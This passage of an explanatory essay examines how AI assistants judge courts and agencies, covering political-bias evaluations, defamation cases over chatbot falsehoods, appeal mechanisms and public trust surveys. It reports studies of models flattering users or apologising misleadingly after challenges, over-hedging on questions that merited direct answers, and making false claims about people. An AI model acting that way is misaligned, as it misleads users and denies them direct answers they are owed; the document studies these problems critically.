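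### Dividing only the part that turns on values

An assistant can reduce the conflict between approval and truth by not treating the whole answer as one thing. Suppose someone asks whether the court was wrong to reinstate the statistics chief. With the details of the case invented, a good answer might read:

> The court ordered the president to reinstate her, and the order is binding unless a higher court suspends or reverses it. The statute allows dismissal only for neglect of duty, and the president didn't allege any. Judges disagree about whether Congress can limit the president's power in this way. The majority followed an older precedent that allows such limits, while the dissent argued that later rulings have undermined it. The majority's argument seems somewhat stronger, but a reversal is quite possible. Whether presidents should be able to dismiss a chief statistician is a question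 of values. Some people care most about keeping official figures free from political pressure. Others think voters should be able to hold someone they elected responsible for every agency.

Only the last paragraph gives the two sides equal treatment. The first paragraph states what anyone can check in the order and the statute, and the second gives both legal arguments but also an estimate of their strength. Someone who thinks the court was wrong may not like the second paragraph, but can see which argument to dispute.

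The assistant's developer would first discard every answer that fails an accuracy check, then look for maximum equal approval among the rest. This would rule out the vague remark about inflation before anybody rated it. Approval might end up lower and less equal as a result, but that seems an acceptable tradeoff for not misleading people.

It is hard to decide which claims belong in the paragraph on disputed matters. A government that dislikes a fact has a reason to get it moved there, and an assistant that deferred to the CDC's new page on vaccines and autism would present the lack of a link between them as disputed. Assistants can also present too many questions as disputed without such pressure. When Fisher and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time, though the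 researchers thought a direct answer was appropriate. Sorting claims therefore needs its own tests, with both questions that deserve balance and questions that don't.

### How companies and researchers measure political lean

AI companies have mostly tested something narrower than approval by both sides. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests for *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), each pair on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as two requests about the parties' healthcare policies. A model was rated even-handed on a pair if it helped equally well with both requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

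Anthropic used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, but GPT-5 gave the same judgement 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Agreement among models doesn't show that they judge text as people do, however. In Feroz and Kunst's first experiment, six OpenAI models playing conservative readers all responded to the milder wording, which had no effect on real conservatives. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response looked neutral but didn't engage with the request.

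OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) measures bias in single responses to about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from neutral to highly charged in either direction. Another model scored the responses for dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, offering personal opinions, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models, and strongly charged liberal questions produced the most biased responses.

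OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred were political, the same estimate would allow bias in up to 1% of political responses. The test also left out answers that rely on web search, although the choice of sources is one of the main ways a verdict about an institution can be slanted.

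Meta has said it wants Llama to be able to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue", as Poole-Dayan and colleagues note. Stray and colleagues criticise all three companies' tests as opaque and too focused on the US left-right divide. Calling the tests opaque seems unfair to Anthropic, which published its questions and grading instructions so that others could rerun its test.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked people to compare models' answers and say which party each answer favoured. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Hall works, users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and a small change to the instructions produced more neutral answers that more users trusted. PARETO reports a similar pattern in newer models. Liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok,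 and the average gap was widest for GPT.

Perceived slant is still an imperfect guide to actual slant. Psychologists have repeatedly found a "hostile media effect", in which committed partisans see balanced coverage as biased against them. And if the questions people ask contain more false claims from one party, an assistant that corrects that party more often will look slanted to the party's supporters, even if every correction is right.

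Looking neutral also differs from representing many views, since a bland answer could seem unslanted by leaving most positions out. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with higher OvertonScores tended to look more slanted in the Stanford study (a correlation of −0.41), but they compared only seven models, so this could easily be chance.

None of these tests measures whether an assistant judges institutions even-handedly. Researchers could test this by swapping the parties in a dispute over a ruling or an agency error, and they wouldn't need to agree on the right verdict.

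### Several openly partisan assistants

If no single answer can satisfy everyone, a market of openly partisan assistants might be more honest. Fisher and colleagues compare this to the press, where readers can learn from several outlets, each with a slant. Users would know each assistant's slant, and no single company could shape everyone's opinion of the courts. People in disputes with institutions also need advocates. Someone appealing against a benefits agency may reasonably want an assistant that looks for every weakness in the agency's case, as a lawyer would.

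A lawyer argues before a judge who also hears the other side, but a person who consults only a partisan assistant hears one side and may take it for a verdict. Labeling the assistant as partisan would be of limited help. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias. Partisan assistants could also split the public into camps that no longer share basic facts.

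Stray and colleagues would prefer several assistants that people across the political spectrum trust, alongside some built for advocacy. Balance reduced participants' approval only modestly on average, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that such assistants could attract partisan users. Participants never had to choose between a balanced assistant and one that agreed with them, and a small difference in approval could add up over months of use. On abortion, where the difference was large, many conservatives might well stop using a balanced assistant.

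Partisan assistants would also fit people less well than their labels imply. Most participants in PARETO took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others, and views on labour unions and the death penalty matched the usual left–right divide poorly. A conservative assistant would give a conservative union member the party's view of a labour ruling, which that person may not share. A single assistant that gives a balanced answer by default and argues either side when asked would serve such people better, provided it keeps the facts the same in all three versions.

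## How a wrong verdict can be challenged and corrected

An assistant that both sides trust will still get some verdicts wrong. Courts and agencies make mistakes too, but people can usually appeal their decisions. The table compares a challenge to an assistant's verdict with an appeal by the benefits applicant who has the dated receipt.

| What an appeal needs | The refused benefit | An assistant's verdict |
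|---|---|---|
| Notice that a decision exists | The agency sends a letter | Usually only the person who asked sees the answer |
| Standing (the right to bring a challenge) | The applicant has it | No general rule gives it to anyone |
| A record of the decision and the evidence | The file holds the application and the reasons | The user has the text and perhaps some links, but not the model's full instructions |
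| An independent reviewer | A tribunal outside the agency | The same assistant, or the company that made it |
| A remedy that reaches later cases | The agency pays, and must follow binding rulings in future | The next answer may repeat the error, and nobody can recall the old ones |

An assistant's answers vary between users and days, so it can be hard even to show that an error exists. Suppose 5% of its answers to a question contain a particular mistake. A company that retries the question 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing the mistake, and would need 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. Google retried claims that its models had got wrong in Full Fact's trial and received correct answers, but those results alone couldn't show whether the errors were gone or just rare.

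A wrong verdict can also affect people who never saw it. A user who doubts an answer at least has the text, but the person or institution it describes may find out only by accident, as a Minnesota solar company did when customers began cancelling contracts. The public also has an interest in correcting errors, because voters may turn against a court that did nothing wrong, but no single voter loses enough to complain. If an assistant wrongly clears an agency, the agency has no reason to object, and users who believe the verdict won't object either.

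### Arguing with the assistant

A user who doubts an answer usually starts by telling the assistant it is wrong. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond. They gave fourteen models 210 questions on seven subjects, including law and politics, that asked for a fact, an explanation or advice. A scripted user then objected in one of six ways: by disputing the fact, the evidence, the model's competence, its agreement with established knowledge or its right to give advice, or by saying that its advice might do harm. The objections ranged from mild ("I don't think that's quite right") to strong ("That's completely false").

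Llama 3.3 70B, one of the fourteen models, classified the 32,340 replies. The models kept their original claim in 65.0% of them, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it in 1.5%. Yet about 85% of replies validated the user, for example by apologising or offering praise, and only 2% openly pushed back. A third contained an explicit apology, but the model kept its claim in 59% of those, so a user could easily mistake an apology for a correction.

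Models differed widely in how often they abandoned their claims. GPT-5.2 did so in 0.8% of replies and a small, older DeepSeek model in 40%. When users challenged legal advice, 49% of replies referred them to a lawyer or another outside source, compared with 14% for political advice. Alnasser and colleagues suggest this is because politics has no single recognised expert to refer people to. Someone contesting a verdict about a government may therefore get little help in finding a better source.

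The scripted users gave no new evidence, and about 96% of the models' first answers to factual questions were right, so the models were usually right to keep those answers. The study doesn't show whether a model would change a wrong verdict for a good reason, such as the applicant's receipt. To find out, researchers would have to challenge right and wrong verdicts with good and bad evidence.

Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and users challenge all 100 answers.

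| How the model responds to challenges | Right answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 90 |
| Always reverses its answer | 10 |
| Reverses 40% of answers, whether right or wrong | 58 |
| Reverses 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones | 93.5 |

The model that never changes its answer scores well, but users who received one of its ten wrong answers can't get it corrected. The model that always reverses gives an agency and its critic whatever answer each wants, so a reversal is no evidence that the first answer was wrong. Challenges improve accuracy in this example only if the model is more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. This is easier to achieve if users object mainly when they have a good reason. If half the challenged answers are wrong, the model only has to reverse wrong answers more often than right ones.

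A model asked to reconsider a verdict is reviewing its own decision, even if it responds perfectly to evidence. A correction made in a private conversation also normally stays there, so the next person to ask may get the original mistake.

### Complaining to the company

The major assistants let users mark an answer as bad and say why. This can help a company find errors, but the user gets no ruling, reasons or deadline. Complaints from prominent people may get more attention. When Elon Musk disliked Grok's answer about the biggest threat to Western civilisation, he promised to fix it, and the answer changed.

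Even prominent people can't always get an AI's false claims about them corrected. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist with a large following, complained on X in December 2023 that Google's Bard chatbot was spreading falsehoods about him. He alleges that a Google employee contacted him the same day, but wrote in February that she had tried to help without success and had handed in her resignation (Adams 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

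Companies can also block a subject. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would break off its answer when it was about to produce certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. A filter like this applies to every later answer, but it also blocks everything true about the person. Blocking the name of a public body such as the CDC would be absurd, because the assistant could then no longer tell anyone whether that body was right.

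### Going to court

Defamation law offers an independent judge and an enforceable remedy. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google for defamation in March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, customers had backed out after Google searches led them to believe that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract and that the company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court.

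Wolf River's claim is relatively strong because it can point to lost contracts and doesn't appear to be a public figure. In the US, a public figure must also prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Only people can know things in this sense, so the plaintiff has to show what somebody at the company knew. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) therefore emphasizes Starbuck's allegation that Google kept publishing the falsehoods after its executives and lawyers knew about them.

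Starbuck's suit, filed in October 2025, lists 22 statements by Google's AI tools, including invented accusations of sexual assault and criminal convictions. Google has not argued that they were true. All 22 came after he sent Google's legal department two written notices that summer. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. She found it possible that the notices had identified the same falsehoods and had reached the people responsible, though the court hadn't seen the notices. At this stage she had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations, so her ruling doesn't mean that Google defamed him.

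Starbuck's evidence of how many people saw the statements shows how hard it is to reconstruct a record from outside. He says Google's own AI told him it had given 2,843,917 users false information about him. Google replied that he couldn't say the system habitually produced falsehoods and then rely on its number. That criticism is fair, and a chatbot's claim about its own logs is poor evidence. But Google, unlike Starbuck, could check the logs, and Adams left the matter for discovery, the stage when each side must hand over relevant documents.

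His earlier suit against Meta, whose chatbot had falsely placed him at the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, ended differently. Duffy, in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*, reports that the settlement made him an adviser to Meta on preventing bias in its AI. A settlement like this can influence the answers that millions of other people receive, though they have no part in negotiating it. Starbuck had a real grievance about what the chatbot said of him, but that gives him no special claim to advise on how it describes everyone else.

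Courts disagree about whether a warning that AI makes mistakes protects the company. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because ChatGPT had shown such warnings. Adams declined to decide the point without evidence of what users had seen. A Munich court rejected a similar defence from Google on 28 May 2026. Two publishers had brought the case because AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, had falsely linked them to scams. According to Connor's report for Deutsche Welle, the court called the overview "a self-contained statement", so Google couldn't simply tell readers to check the links.

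The Munich case also shows why a remedy has to cover later answers. After the publishers sent Google a formal warning, a search returned a response much like the earlier ones (PPC Land, *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*). The court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation (PPC Land, *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*). Google called the errors "specific and narrow" and said it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*).

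James Keene makes a similar complaint in Illinois, where a federal judge let part of his case proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that AI Overviews kept showing false claims about him until late that month, long after he had told Google they were wrong. One answer cited Wikipedia for the claim that he was serving a life sentence, but he says the article contained no such claim.

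None of these plaintiffs is a public institution. US constitutional law bars governments from suing over criticism of how they govern, and English courts have barred public authorities from suing for defamation since 1993. There is good reason for this, since officials could otherwise use public money to silence critics. But as a result, defamation law usually can't correct a false verdict that a court broke the law or an agency invented its figures. Wolf River can sue over an invented action by the attorney general only because the invention harmed Wolf River. A judge whom an assistant falsely accused of taking a bribe could also sue, but only over that accusation, not over what the answer said about the ruling.

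### Data protection and the EU's platform rules

European data-protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected without proving malice or lost income. The Austrian privacy group noyb has tried to use this right against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained that ChatGPT got a public figure's date of birth wrong, and that OpenAI had said it could block information about him but not correct it. In March 2025 noyb complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. It isn't clear whether regulators have ruled on either complaint.

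These rights cover information about identifiable people, so they too are of little use against a false verdict about an agency. The EU's Digital Services Act covers more subjects, but its rules suit disputes over posts. Online platforms must explain why they removed a post and let users challenge the decision, including before an outside dispute body. A false statement about how an agency calculates inflation is rarely illegal, and a user who gets one in a private chat has no removal to challenge.

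The act has stricter rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce risks to society, including to elections and public debate. X is subject to these rules, so regulators could examine Grok's public replies. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, and late that year the European Commission was considering whether to apply the stricter rules to it.

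Of the legal routes, this one comes closest to covering verdicts about institutions. It could make a company reduce a recurring error about courts, but it wouldn't give anyone a ruling on a particular answer. The Commission would also have a conflict of interest if the answers criticised it.

### Wikipedia and Community Notes

People can already get claims about institutions corrected on Wikipedia without a lawsuit. Every article has a talk page where anyone can propose a change and argue for it, and a history that records each edit. Wikipedia asks people with a personal stake, such as an agency's press officer, to propose changes on the talk page instead of editing the article themselves. Volunteer editors then try to agree on what to change, based on published sources. If they correct the article, every later reader sees the correction.

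An assistant could adopt Wikipedia's public record and its rule about people with a stake. But Wikipedia works partly because everyone is arguing about the same text, while an assistant writes a new answer each time. Wikipedia's editors also rely on published sources, so they can't correct an official error that no outside source has reported. And correcting an article won't necessarily correct the assistant's answers, as Keene's complaint about the Wikipedia citation illustrates.

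X's Community Notes offers a way to choose reviewers whom neither side controls, because a volunteer's note appears only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In simplified form, the system predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

*r* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generously the user rates, and *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ measures how well the note fits the user's viewpoint. *i*ₙ is the support that viewpoint doesn't explain, and X shows the note if *i*ₙ is high enough. Suppose 80 left-leaning raters find a note helpful and 20 right-leaning raters don't. The note would win a majority vote, but viewpoint explains the pattern, so *i*ₙ stays too low for X to show it.

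Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, though volunteers still decide which ones appear. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran one such system for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters more often described the AI notes as neutral and well sourced.

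A smaller share of the AI notes was displayed (13%, compared with 18% of the human ones), probably because the AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, which left less time to collect ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes again scored slightly higher than the human ones.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), from X's own team, report even wider use in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. The system they describe wrote 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI notes. The number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86% since AI writers joined. X has an interest in these figures, but it publishes the ratings and the scoring code, so others can check the results.

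This model has two weaknesses as a way to appeal Grok's verdicts. First, X's system uses Grok models to write its notes, so a note could repeat the mistake it was supposed to correct. Human raters might catch the mistake, but they may know no more about a price index than the person who asked. Second, a correct note that the CDC's new page misleads readers about vaccines and autism might never win enough support from people who distrust vaccines. Agreement across viewpoints is a good reason to display a correction, but a reviewer shouldn't reject a correction backed by good evidence just because one side dislikes it.

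### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board looks most like a court. Since 2020 it has heard appeals over posts on Facebook and Instagram and published its reasons. Meta has agreed to follow its decisions on individual posts but can decline its wider policy recommendations.

Meta's Oversight Board depends on Meta for evidence. When the board reviewed Donald Trump's suspension in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions, and the company declined to answer seven of them. An outside reviewer of an AI assistant's verdict would need far more from the assistant's developer, such as the model's instructions and the documents it retrieved.

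Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, accepts that bodies like the board can make decisions less arbitrary. But they can justify only how a company uses its power, not why it should have that power. A similar board for ChatGPT could make ChatGPT's verdicts fairer, but it would not give OpenAI the right to act as an arbiter.

### Designing an appeal for verdicts

Abiri argues that law can encourage legitimacy, meaning perceived legitimacy, through three principles. "Integration" means making the rules for AI in places that a community already accepts as authoritative, such as legislatures. "Familiarity" means publishing rules, reasons and changes in forms that people know how to use. "Contestation" means giving people a "credible second look", with an accessible way to complain, an impartial reviewer and a remedy that changes something.

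Abiri would require appeal reviewers to meet short, published deadlines and explain their decisions in terms of the published rules. Companies could not choose which cases reviewers hear or withhold the records reviewers need. A public register would list appeals, outcomes and any resulting rule changes. Abiri warns that without these powers an appeal is only for show, and that people learn this.

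The proposal covers AI systems in general, and it fits a refused benefit better than a chatbot's opinion of a court. Nobody could hold a hearing for every disputed answer. An appeal system for verdicts could instead deal with recurring errors, in the following steps:

1. The company gives each answer about a public institution a reference number. It keeps the model version, instructions and sources for a limited time, and releases the user's conversation only with permission.
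2. Anyone can challenge a verdict, including people it doesn't mention, by identifying the sentence they think is wrong and supplying evidence. The reviewer groups similar challenges and starts with those that could do the most harm.
3. The reviewer asks the assistant the question many times, in different wordings, to find out how often the error occurs.
4. A panel independent of both the company and the disputed institution decides by a fixed date and publishes its reasons.
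5. The company fixes the error, and the reviewer repeats the test. If 59 new answers are all free of it, the reviewer can be 95% confident that it occurs in less than about 5% of answers to those questions. The company then notifies users who received the wrong answer, if they have agreed to such messages.

The panel's powers should depend on the kind of claim. If an assistant misreports the inflation figure, the panel can require a correction. If the assistant says the court was wrong to reinstate the statistics chief, the panel can require it to add a precedent it left out, but shouldn't dictate which legal argument is stronger. If the assistant discusses whether dismissing her was a good decision, the panel can correct the facts and check that the answer treats both sides fairly.

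Other assistants could also retrieve the panel's published decisions, which would quickly spread both corrections and the panel's mistakes. Assistants should therefore treat a decision as evidence, with its reasons attached, and the panel should reopen a case when somebody brings new evidence.

Abiri's principle of integration is hard to apply here because legislatures, regulators and courts are the subjects of the disputed verdicts. A legislature is still a natural body to create the panel and require companies to fund it. It could set the panel's budget for several years at a time and share the appointments among several bodies, so that no single institution controlled a majority.

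### When a government brings the challenge

Governments would be among the most capable users of a system for challenging verdicts, because they have lawyers, press officers and a constant interest in what people say about them. Some of their challenges would be right. If an assistant invents an attorney general's lawsuit against a company, as Google's allegedly did, it misinforms the public about the government as well as harming the company.

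But governments could also use the system to suppress true criticism. Singapore's 2019 law on online falsehoods lets a minister order people to post a correction beside a statement the minister considers false. Anyone who disagrees must first ask the minister to withdraw the order and can go to court only if the minister refuses. One of the first orders concerned an opposition politician's post about state-linked investments. The government therefore judges its critics' statements before a court can, though a minister may be right in a given case.

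The CDC's change of position on vaccines and autism would be a hard test for an appeal system. After November 2025, the agency could have cited its own web page to challenge every assistant that still said flatly that vaccines don't cause autism. An appeal panel that accepted official statements as proof would have replaced correct answers with misleading ones. Like an assistant, the panel should accept the page only as proof of what the CDC now says.

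Even a panel that decides every challenge correctly could tilt an assistant's verdicts towards the government. Suppose an assistant gives 100 wrong verdicts about agencies, half of them too harsh and half too lenient. Agencies challenge 80% of the harsh ones, while members of the public challenge 10% of the lenient ones. After the panel corrects these, 10 harsh verdicts and 45 lenient ones remain. The assistant is more accurate than before, but most of its remaining errors favour the agencies.

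To prevent this, the panel would have to look for lenient errors itself, by testing random samples of unchallenged verdicts. It should also publish every government request, including informal ones that a company passes on, and leave the disputed answer in place until it has ruled. A government that wanted a criticism withdrawn would then have to produce its evidence in public, where the critic could answer it.

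## Whether people who distrust institutions will accept any assistant

An independent panel could correct an assistant's mistakes, but people who distrust official bodies might distrust the panel too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, reported in 2026 that 43% of people in 33 of its member countries had little or no trust in their national government. That survey didn't cover the US, where only 27% of people trust the federal government, according to a poll that Gordon (2026) cites in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*. If people who distrust official bodies would accept an assistant's verdict, the assistant could help resolve disputes that no official can.

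### Trust in chatbots and in their makers

The best-known evidence that people who distrust institutions might accept an AI assistant comes from Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, the non-profit that helped Anthropic consult the public in 2023. Each round surveys about a thousand people from around 70 countries. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* explains that participants rate how far they trust AI chatbots to act in their best interests and AI companies to do what is right. In the fourth round, 58% trusted their chatbot and 28% trusted elected officials, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*.

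The project's own posts give several other figures. The table compares the fourth round with pooled results from *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, the annual index in *How the World Lives with AI*, a post by research director Zarinah Agnew, the annual review in *Democracy and AI*, and the Collective Intelligence Project's ninth round.

| Survey or summary | Trust chatbots | Trust AI companies | Think AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives |
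|---|---|---|---|
| Round 4 (May 2025, 1,052 people) | 58% | – | 38% |
| Rounds 3, 4 and 6 (March to August 2025, 3,076 people) | 50% | – | 38% |
| 2025 index (seven rounds, over 6,000 people) | 55% | 34% | 37% |
| Agnew's post | 56.6% | 34.6% | 37% |
| 2025 annual review | – | – | 58% |
| Round 9 (1,103 people) | – | – | 36.6% |

The 58% in the annual review is probably a mix-up, because it matches the share who trusted chatbots in round 4, and every other summary puts agreement with that statement at 37% or 38%. The index also states that 58% trust chatbots "more than elected representatives", which doesn't follow from the round 4 figures. If 58% trust chatbots and 28% trust officials, the share who trust chatbots but not officials could be as low as 30%. The pooled 50% is harder to explain, because the other two rounds would have to average about 46% to fit with the 58%, a big swing within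 a few months. The posts may count lukewarm answers differently.

The gap in trust between chatbots and their makers is more consistent. Agnew reports that 15.5% distrust chatbots, while 36.9% distrust AI companies. The wording of the questions might explain some of this, since acting in my interests is different from doing what is right. But *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) also reports that most American voters don't trust AI companies' leaders to make decisions in society's best interests, and Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) reports that people trust the makers even less than the technology. Trusting a chatbot but not its maker is risky because the maker can change the chatbot overnight, as xAI has done with Grok.

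Global Dialogues probably overstates how much the general public trusts chatbots. Participants in round 9 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 67% were under 35. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) cites surveys in which most people didn't trust AI to provide medical care or legal advice, and one in which people trusted AI about as little as they trusted politicians. The Reuters Institute found that fewer people trust news from chatbots than trust most news. In a University of South Carolina survey, people had more confidence in AI tools than in political parties or media outlets, but lack of trust was the main reason they gave for avoiding ChatGPT.

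Someone who trusts chatbots more than politicians may still trust judges most. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that in round 6, family doctors ranked first for trust and chatbots second, while elected representatives and civil servants came near the bottom. But the OECD found that people tend to trust courts considerably more than national governments.

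### Allies and arbiters

People who trust a source to act in their interests expect it to take their side, but an arbiter has to be willing to decide against them, and the other side has to accept it too. People trust their family doctor to look after them, which is why their insurer wouldn't let the doctor decide whether it owes them money. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) calls the comparison between chatbots and elected officials "apples-to-oranges". One difference is that an official has to weigh the interests of thousands of constituents who disagree, while a chatbot usually answers one person at a time.

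People may trust chatbots partly because chatbots agree with them. In the 2025 index, 44.5% of people said that talking to AI had made them more certain of their beliefs, and only 4.8% said it had made them less certain. Some of them surely learned good reasons for what they already thought. But an assistant would also win the trust of two quarrelling neighbours if it told each that the council had favoured the other, though it might lose that trust once they compared answers.

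Round 9 came closer to asking about judging. When participants chose how they would like community decisions handled, 49.7% wanted an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide, and 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them. Only 8.4% wanted another person to decide for them, so many participants would object to handing the decision to anyone. Asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% still said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Most participants therefore seem to think that greater accuracy doesn't by itself give an AI the right to decide. The survey didn't ask whether they would accept an assistant's opinion that a judge had set the wrong sentence.

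### Whether a machine seems more neutral than an expert

People who think fact-checkers, professors and judges all belong to the other political side may not think the same of a machine, which has no vote, career or friends in government. Psychologists call the assumption that machines are objective and accurate the "machine heuristic". The assumption can be wrong, because people choose what a machine learns from and what it may say, but it could make a machine's verdict easier to accept.

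Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* describes a study, led by the university, in which 291 people in the US saw six headlines in imitation social media posts. Labels credited the fact-check to either an AI system or a human. Participants trusted the two about equally, because AI seemed objective but also seemed to lack human judgement. They preferred AI for spotting suspicious wording and humans for piecing together evidence from several sources. Deciding whether an agency erred usually requires the second skill, so seeming objective may help an assistant least in disputes about institutions.

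Other experiments have looked for differences between political groups. Chae and Tewksbury ran three, with 3,978 people in total, in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*. Some participants believed the fact-checks they read came from humans, and others believed AI had written or retrieved them. The fact-checks helped both groups tell true claims from false ones, including people who didn't start with a good opinion of AI. Republicans sometimes perceived less political bias when they believed AI was involved, which is encouraging, but the effect was too inconsistent to rely on.

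Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, showed 1,450 Republicans imitation posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Some posts carried a label from AI, independent fact-checkers or Community Notes. Across all the labels, the share of misleading posts that people reacted to, reposted or commented on fell by 1.8 percentage points from 57.5%. AI labels reduced engagement most, while labels from independent fact-checkers made no reliable difference. Hegemann suggests, as one possible explanation, that Republicans may see AI as less biased. Engagement is an imperfect measure of belief, because people sometimes comment on a post to mock it.

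In a study of 370 social media users in the US and UK, AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human fact-checks did, but mainly among progressives (University of Colorado Boulder, *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives*). Conservatives reacted about the same to both and relied more on the reputation of the news source.

The studies' dates may explain part of the difference. The two-country study took place in 2020 and 2022, when few people had talked to a chatbot. Hegemann also mentions a 2020 study in which AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information. Conservatives may have warmed to AI since then, although the studies also differ in topics, measures and sample sizes. If attitudes can change that much in a few years, they could easily change again.

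Party is also only a rough stand-in for distrust of institutions. A Republican who distrusted the CDC in 2024 may trust it more since it rewrote its page on vaccines and autism, and a Democrat may trust it less. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* cites more direct evidence from a 2025 study by Benjamin Horne, which found that among people with little trust in news organisations, warning labels from AI lowered trust in headlines more than labels from other sources did.

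But these experiments tested labels on news and politicians' claims, not verdicts that clear an institution of wrongdoing. People who distrust an agency will probably welcome an assistant's finding that the agency erred, whatever they think of AI. To learn whether they accept an assistant as an arbiter, researchers would have to compare how they react to the same well-supported verdicts in the agency's favour from an assistant and from a human expert.

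### Telling people that the assistant is biased

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how attacking an assistant's neutrality affects its influence. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that orthodox academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. The beliefs didn't all favour the same party.

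Participants rated how strongly they held one of these beliefs on a scale from 0 to 4, exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT, and then rated the belief again. ChatGPT had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without inventing evidence. Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens, chosen at random:

- **Control:** a waiting screen with no information.
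- **General notice:** AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, so people shouldn't treat them as definitive on contested issues.
- **Lighter warning:** ChatGPT's training data may lean towards the other party.
- **Stronger warning:** the same text, plus facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

In the stronger warning, Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated to many Democrats. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticised their party.

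| Screen | Average fall in belief (points) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.20 | – |
| General notice | Not detectably different from the control | – |
| Lighter warning | 0.93 | 23% |
| Stronger warning | 0.86 | 28% |

The true reduction from the stronger warning could plausibly be between 16% and 40%. The warning also lowered the share of people who completely reversed their view, from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general notice had no detectable effect, so people seem to have reacted much more to hearing that the assistant favoured their opponents than to hearing that it might be biased in some unspecified way.

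Participants who saw the stronger warning wrote more than the control group and argued more with ChatGPT, judging by another model's comparisons of the transcripts. Afterwards they were slightly less willing to have AI challenge their opinions again. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats, and no sign that the effect was limited to strong partisans or to people who already distrusted AI.

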